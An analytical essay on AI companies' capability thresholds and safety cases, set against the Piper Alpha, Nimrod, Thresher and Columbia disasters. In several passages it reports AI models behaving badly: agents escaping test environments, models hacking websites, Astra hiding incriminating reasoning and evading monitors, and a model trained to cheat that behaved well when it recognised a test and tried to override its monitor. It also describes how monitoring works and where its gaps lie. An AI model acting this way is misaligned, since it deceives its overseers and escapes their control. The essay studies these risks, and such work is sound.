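The three leading American developers each have a threshold for models that help relatively unskilled people make biological or chemical weapons. The wording below comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.1 of Google's framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High" level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People "with basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
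| How much help | The model can "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| With what result | They make or obtain, and use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | They can create known biological or chemical threats | "Additional expected harm at severe scale", including from radiological and nuclear threats |
| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
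| Safeguards | At least its existing protections, including filters, access controls and security | Security and misuse protections that meet its "High" standard | Protection against theft of the model, plus safeguards chosen for the case |
| When they are enough | A "strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The residual risk is at "an acceptable level" |

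The last row contains no numbers, and Anthropic's entry is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee it will. However, Anthropic's Risk Reports must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat model and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is more than a threshold rule requires, but a company that judges risk and benefit afterwards can accept more risk when the benefits look attractive.

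OpenAI and Google compare a model with a fixed point in the past when they decide whether it has reached the threshold. This stops a company from ignoring a dangerous ability because last year's models already had it. But both companies take rivals' models into account when they decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other developers' models already pose. Google reasons that its release probably adds little danger if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public.

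It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

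Its threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define, and Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the overall rate of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. AI could greatly speed up research without meeting this second test if other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall rate level. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement. Even if the new definition is better, a company that redefines a limit as its models approach it loses some of the protection of having set the limit in advance.

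### Astra reaches a limit

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI would then have to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards would have to reduce the risk sufficiently both during development and after release. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified them and expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical.

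On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a model that acts through software tools), including during training, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, was less reassured, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test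 environments at least three times in three weeks.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It also described the new monitoring, in which small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

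In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks, but it later planned to change the framework.

The company restarted the large training run on 28 August and rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI published strong evidence for the rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate exercise led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it.

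OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past the model's refusals within eight attempts. The attacker would still have to get past the separate filters and monitors, and OpenAI did not estimate how often someone would defeat all of these safeguards.

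The evidence on Astra acting without permission was mixed. OpenAI ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, giving each model the chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards that OpenAI had just strengthened, so this finding weakens the argument for release more than a flaw in a minor safeguard would.

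The safeguards also had drawbacks for users. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did | What the public could check |
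|---|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | Paused work that did not meet its new requirements and let other work continue | That OpenAI announced a pause, but not which work stopped or for how long |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring | OpenAI's descriptions of these measures |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced on 18 August that it would change the framework, then rated Astra under the existing thresholds | The dates |
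| Publish the tests and the reasons for release | Published test results and a system card | The published results, and later the behaviour of the released model |

Whether OpenAI complied with its own rule depends on how one reads "halt". On a strict reading, it should have stopped all work on Astra until it had a complete Critical standard, and it did not. On a looser reading, the new security requirements were that standard, and work that met them could continue. The framework permits the looser reading because it requires OpenAI only to *specify* the safeguards before it resumes. The company decides what to specify, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that found a possible catastrophic failure could not write the standard for accepting it.

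OpenAI acted on a suspicion before it had proof, and accepted delays and large computing costs. This is evidence that a capability threshold can influence a company under commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence that a threshold alone would be enough, because OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other models. Only 27 days passed between the first warning about Astra and its release.

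### How the pledges to pause changed

In May 2025, Anthropic still called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this language in February 2026. GovAI points out that the pledge had always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding.

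Anthropic gave several reasons for the change besides the danger of falling behind less careful competitors. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, the US government had moved slowly on safety, and one company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. GovAI adds that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

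Anthropic's current policy makes firm promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The promises therefore do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor cannot make such an argument, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to slow down.

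OpenAI has a similar exception. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. Google recommends specific levels of security against theft, but believes they would be of little use to society unless the whole industry adopted them.

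These exceptions rest on *marginal risk*, the risk that one company's model adds to the risk that already exists. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, which together lead to one catastrophe every 100 years. If one company withdraws its model, attackers can use the other four, and the risk hardly falls. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is close to zero, so none withdraws its model, and the catastrophe remains just as likely. An aviation regulator avoids this problem by applying the same limit to every manufacturer.

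Critics see a breach of trust as well as a practical problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside reviewers to grade the industry. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so their grades are not neutral, but readers can check this finding by comparing the old and new policies.

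GovAI's analysts initially disliked Anthropic's change but came to accept most of it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still expected the change to increase the chance of releasing a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without also adopting the new Risk Reports. They also thought that if solving the problem requires collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

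## Arguing in writing that a system is safe enough

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release without estimating how often someone would defeat them all. In several older industries, the operator of a dangerous system has to write a *safety case*, a document that explains how its evidence supports the conclusion that the system is safe enough.

### Claims, evidence and the step between them

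A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides a top claim into sub-claims and supports each with evidence. A hazard analysis such as STPA identifies the dangers that the sub-claims have to cover.

In a safety case for the imaginary reactor with a diesel generator and a steam pump, the top claim could be that power cuts will melt the core less than once in 10,000 years. The sub-claims would be that power cuts happen about once in ten years, that the generator fails at most one time in a hundred, that the pump fails at most one time in fifty, and that the two fail independently. The evidence for the generator would be a log of 1,000 test starts with ten failures.

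The log supports the sub-claim only if someone can explain why test starts on dry afternoons, with a mechanic present, are a good guide to a start at night in a storm. This linking step is the *argument*, and a case can fail there even when all its evidence is true. The operator may also have excellent records for both machines but no evidence that the machines fail independently. A reviewer who asked for that evidence would find that they share a battery, which raises the risk above the limit in the top claim.

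Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers sometimes leave out the argument connecting evidence to a claim. In one published template for AI, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Many engineers draw the whole case as a diagram, which makes a missing step easier to spot.

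### Why Britain required safety cases offshore

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump that was out of service. The day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate, but the night shift did not know this. Fuel leaked past the plate and exploded, and the fire later burst the pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

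A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. An inspector with a list of detailed rules can find only breaches of rules that somebody has thought to write, and the operator knows its platform far better. Cullen's 1990 report therefore recommended that each operator be required to show in a safety case that it had identified and controlled its major hazards. Britain had used safety cases for nuclear plants since 1965, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 extended them to oil and gas. An operator could then run a platform only if the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case.

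Under this arrangement, the organisation that knows most about the dangers is responsible for finding them, but it also wants to conclude that its system is safe.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct, which ran close to the fuel system because of design decisions made decades earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

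The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and found, in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that most people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

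He also criticised military safety cases in general. Turned round, his criticisms are useful tests for any such document:

- The people who have to act on it can read and understand it.
- It concentrates on the hazards that could kill many people, instead of giving trivial ones equal space.
- It describes the system as people now run and maintain it, rather than as its designers intended.
- Its authors know the system, and the people who operate it contributed.
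- The work was in proportion to the risk.
- The authors looked for reasons why the system might be unsafe, and were free to conclude that it was.
- Auditors checked the reasoning as well as the procedure.
- The owner keeps the document up to date and uses it.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The most detailed AI document of this kind is Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which is 186 pages long with some parts removed for publication. It grew out of a rule in the company's earlier policy that, once a model could automate enough AI research, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of *misalignment* (roughly, a model acting on aims its developers would reject). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run, written before any model had reached that point. By February 2026 Anthropic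 found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached it, and had begun writing sabotage reports for its strongest models without waiting for certainty. Its policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

The August report covers three dangers: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment is the closest to a safety case. It concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2", which is slightly more capable overall and which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe. They include doing safety research badly on purpose, hiding flaws in code to help later models, tampering with training data, copying itself out of the company, and distorting a government's decisions. It then makes eight claims:

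1. The models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations is low, though Anthropic is less confident about this.
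5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from the kind that appears only in particular situations.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment that affects many situations.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient, so the eight pathways leave out little of the risk.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment is low.

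The claim about covert capabilities rests mostly on tests in which the models did poorly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. For known misalignment, Anthropic argues that the bad behaviour it has seen came from models trying too hard to complete a task and was not catastrophic. For unknown misalignment, the evidence is that nobody has observed any in similar models, in training or in use.

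The safeguards are familiar. AI systems monitor much of what the models do inside the company, and staff review the most worrying cases. AI systems also check code changes, engineers isolate test environments, and security measures protect the model weights. Anthropic expects that a model trying to cause harm would try repeatedly, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one in 20 would be almost 99%. But the chances would not be independent if the model could tell which activity was unmonitored, and Anthropic concedes that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict.

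### How the claims combine

Anthropic treats the total risk as the sum of the risks from each kind of misalignment. Each risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm the safeguards would miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it does | Share the safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
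| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

The entries are words, so readers have to supply their own numbers. For unknown misalignment across many situations, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" mitigation to mean that safeguards prevent 60% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4% of the harm such misalignment could do. Another reader could just as fairly choose 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%, about six times as much.

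thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects even "somewhat likely", because a company that has not detected a problem has probably not mitigated it either. If he is right and the safeguards prevent none of the harm, the first reader's figure rises from 0.4% to 1%. An error in "very unlikely" could matter much more. If the true probability were 10% instead of 1%, the figure would be ten times higher.

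That probability depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities. Nobody has observed severe misalignment, but this is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false, so the claim has the same role as the reactor's shared battery. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, and that if they do, severe misalignment is 30% likely and the safeguards miss 90% of the harm. The probability becomes 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 3%, nearly eight times the first reader's estimate of 0.4%. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the models can hide what they are doing. These numbers are illustrative, but a table that rates each factor separately does not show this kind of dependence.

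Anthropic thought its claims would probably still support the "very low" rating it had given in February, but it chose "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents and its own greater uncertainty. thezvi points out that the total risk could not be "very low", since the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone is "low". He leans towards "medium", but the levels have no strict definition, so neither he nor Anthropic can establish which rating is right. Nor can anyone compare "low" with a numerical limit such as the Health and Safety Executive's one in 5,000 a year.

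Anthropic admits that it could be wrong about covert capabilities, that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow, and that deliberate underperformance is hard to detect. On Model 2, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in ability.

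This loss of confidence means Anthropic's case has to depend more on how its models behave and less on what they are unable to do. In the 2025 pilot, one of the main claims was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. If a model cannot carry out a long plan, it cannot carry out a long act of sabotage, whatever its aims. By August 2026, Model 2 could diagnose 62.8% of a set of difficult problems from Anthropic's past research. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

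### Applying the Nimrod tests

The Risk Report does well on several of Haddon-Cave's tests. Anthropic's own experts write it, and they consult the people who run the systems. Bowman recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the pilot took six months and required information from hundreds of people. Anthropic also updates its analysis in regular reports, and promises a separate one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly.

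The document is so long that even thezvi, who reads such documents regularly, called it rough to get through. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats, especially since cybersecurity incidents were the reason for raising the misalignment rating.

The most serious failure of the Nimrod safety case was that it did not describe the system as it really was. Anthropic's February report had the same fault. It rated the risk from biological weapons as very low while the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make them were off for some traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. In August Anthropic disclosed the gap and changed the February rating to "low". The gap does not mean that anyone misused the chats,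 but a safety argument that relies on a safeguard is worth little where the safeguard is switched off.

A similar mismatch can arise before a model goes into internal use. Anthropic now reviews the risk before that point, which is an improvement, but most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. The imaginary release committee made the same mistake when it relied on the March tests in May.

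It is harder to judge whether Anthropic looked for reasons to think its models unsafe. It published embarrassing facts that it could have withheld, which is evidence that it did. But thezvi objects that its argument often takes the clearest form of a danger, shows that this form is unlikely, and concludes that the whole danger is unlikely. Answering eight listed pathways to harm does not show that a ninth would also fail. The Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere had the same weakness, because it left a reaction off its list. Anthropic's misalignment argument also excludes honest mistakes, yet thezvi thinks much of the harm in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

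He also doubts that Anthropic would notice the problems it expects to catch. Its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of past tests, which it began because of the events at OpenAI.

Outsiders have checked the reasoning in earlier reports more closely than in this one. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but that reason is weaker for Model 2. METR (2026) also reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, could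 have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, a limitation Haddon-Cave also criticized in military audits. GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still depend largely on the company's own reporting.

### When a model recognises the test

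A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, unlike an aircraft wing, which bends the same amount whether or not an engineer is measuring it. Anthropic warns in its policy that future models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

Good behaviour in a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have behaved worse. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a model would sabotage its developer's work. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes the test and a saboteur passes one time in five. If the model passes, the chance that it is a saboteur falls to about 1%. Now suppose that a saboteur recognises the test nine times in ten and always behaves well when it does, but still passes only one time in five when it doesn't. It will pass 92% of the time, so a pass lowers our estimate only from 5% to 4.6%. Further tests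 of the same type would add little if the model could recognise them all by the same clue.

A test can look reassuring because the model is untrustworthy, as an experiment in Anthropic's August report shows. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating, and then gave it programming tasks that invited cheating. When they presented the tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that the tasks were meant to test honesty. The same description made no significant difference to the version from before this training. When the researchers told the trained model that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. Because they had deliberately produced a model that cheats, the experiment does not show how common such models are.

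The problem also affects current products. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. According to its system card, the new model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. The better score could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of evaluations, or both. OpenAI could try to find out which by reading the model's written reasoning, but in some tests the model had also become better at evading monitors that read it.

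Anthropic holds that models' ability to recognise tests only partly undermines its assessments. This is reasonable as an average across models, but thezvi argues that recognition does the most damage when a model is dangerous and has a reason to behave well, which is the case that matters. Events since August give some support to the sceptics. After investigating cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic concluded that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking puzzle with no legitimate solution. Test recognition may not have caused the failure, since an audit can also miss a behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

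Evidence from ordinary use is harder for a model to fake. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI developer can likewise monitor a new model doing real work inside the company before releasing it. This helps detect frequent behaviour, but a model that would cause harm only in a rare situation might work well for months before that situation arises.

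Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, does not consider these assessments critical yet. Its reason is that models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring of 2026, seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the test results. This judgement applies to one generation of models and will not hold for later ones if their abilities keep growing.

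### Whether AI developers can write a strong case

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. Their main criticism is that many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour without finding it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want the case for an AI system to start before training, record what the developer did about each hazard, and continue until the system goes out of use. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made.

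The Hugging Face break-in supports their point, because it happened during an internal test. The criticism applies less to the August Risk Report, which covers internal use and considers whether today's models could corrupt later ones.

Starting earlier would not remove the main difficulty, however. Engineers know fairly well how a thicker turbine blade changes an engine, so they can cite the design as evidence. AI developers cannot yet predict a model's aims from its training as reliably. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the misalignment in its cybersecurity incidents, and it only hypothesizes that changes to training have since reduced the problem. A record of design decisions would show that the developer had been careful, but not that the decisions had worked.

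For this reason, some researchers doubt that a *high-assurance* case, one that would justify great confidence that the risk is very low, is possible soon. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce such cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. He also worries that writing a safety case hinders clear thinking, because its writers set out to defend a conclusion, and he would prefer companies to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk. Haddon-Cave had a worry like Greenblatt's and proposed renaming the documents "risk cases", but the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

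Experience with writing weaker cases is more encouraging. Bowman reports that work on a real system exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, and that existing models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. thezvi was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic has disclosed so much that it could have withheld. Anthropic's policy also requires it to report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier descriptions, as they did with the contractors' chats.

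A company's published argument can also unintentionally weaken an outsider's confidence that a system is safe. thezvi assumed that Anthropic had presented its best arguments, found them weaker than he expected, and became modestly less confident that the risk was low. He could not have drawn that conclusion from a rating alone. Anthropic requires relatively little of a first case on misalignment, which may be simple and rely mainly on what a model cannot do. It expects to need stronger evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out, and Model 2 has already brought it closer to that point.

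## Who can overrule the people running the programme

A written safety argument can stop a project only if the person judging it is free to reject it. At Anthropic, one of the two people who judge these arguments is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's sales and launch dates. The US Navy gives these responsibilities to different people, an arrangement it adopted after losing a submarine.

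### Why schedule and safety go to different people

Suppose a project manager can save two weeks by skipping a check, and skipping it causes a serious accident one time in a hundred. The manager is certain to save the time, and superiors will notice, but the accident will probably never happen. A manager who skips the check on 20 projects has an 82% chance of finishing all of them safely and will look efficient. Careful people can make this mistake too, because each success seems to confirm that the check was unnecessary.

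One remedy is to let someone who gains nothing from the two weeks decide about the check. That person needs enough knowledge to argue with the manager's engineers, and a budget that the manager cannot cut. However, someone who answers only for safety has little reason to accept any risk, and the manager may begin to treat safety as another department's job.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, described the probable sequence to Congress. A pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the pipes carrying the air that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

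*Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. About 14% were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, builders met very exact standards for the nuclear plant but treated the standards for the rest of the submarine as goals so they could finish on time.

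Two months after the loss, the Navy created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out and those that help a flooding submarine to surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. By 2003, SUBSAFE divided authority among three offices:

- The *programme manager* controls cost and schedule, and is also accountable for meeting the safety requirements.
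- The *technical authority* sets the requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The *safety and quality assurance office* audits everyone who does the work.

To certify a submarine, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The manager has to meet the requirements and cannot waive one to save time, so safety remains part of the manager's job. The technical authority can accept a risk by granting a waiver, but the Navy treats waivers as exceptions.

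Certification depends on what the Navy calls *objective quality evidence*, records that people make and sign as they work, such as a form for each weld or pressure test. Sullivan explained that if a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, even if an excellent welder did the work perfectly. Under this rule, the tests on *Thresher* would have counted as evidence for only 145 joints, and the shipyard would have had to produce evidence for the other 2,855. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repair has to create new records, which keeps the certificate accurate as the submarine changes.

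Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified in 2003. It lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The Navy lost no certified submarine in those 40 years or in the two decades that followed. The fall is much too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE does not explain all of it, because submarines of the 1920s were far cruder than those of the 1970s.

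The programme also weakened for a time. The Navy ordered a full evaluation in 1984 and made the audit office an independent organisation in 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began. Reviewers then found that people had become complacent because of past success and were again starting to treat standards as goals. After the 1985 reform, the auditors were independent of the programme managers but still part of the Navy. In 2003 they belonged to the same directorate as the official who certified submarines after major repairs. An AI company could copy this degree of separation without waiting for a regulator.

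### What NASA lacked

On 1 February 2003 the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

The Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, safety and technical requirements, and could waive those requirements. NASA had safety offices, but they depended on the programme for most of their money. The investigators described this as "buying" safety. The programme bought less checking when it had less money, and the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the managers they were supposed to oversee. One official held four safety roles across the programme, the Johnson Space Center and NASA headquarters, and had to give an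 independent assessment of his own activities.

NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. Some waivers were unavoidable because engineers could not redesign or replace the part, but waivers had become the norm for these items.

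During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The investigators called this an inversion of the burden of proof, because managers of a dangerous operation should have to show that it is safe. The safety staff at the meetings were largely silent.

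NASA had received similar advice for decades. Congress demanded separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and a presidential commission asked for an independent one after the loss of *Challenger*. NASA created the offices but left their funding tied to the programmes. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board went further and recommended a technical authority that was funded by headquarters, had no responsibility for cost or schedule, and alone could grant waivers. This authority would also verify that each Shuttle was ready for launch.

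Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, did not want safety to depend on senior managers stepping in at the last moment. SpaceNews quoted him as expecting "cost and schedule pressures" to return within about 18 months, when managers would be less likely to step in.

The investigators based their advice partly on the good records of SUBSAFE, the Navy's reactor programme and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. These records are weaker evidence than they seem, because the investigators did not count organisations that had independent safety offices and failed anyway. Launches involving the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but the Air Force may also have chosen more reliable rockets. The evidence from NASA itself is more direct, because the investigators could trace how particular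 warnings failed to reach anyone with the power to act.

### Who decides inside an AI company

The table compares SUBSAFE with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| | SUBSAFE | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | The technical authority and the safety office | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company | Anthropic's own experts |
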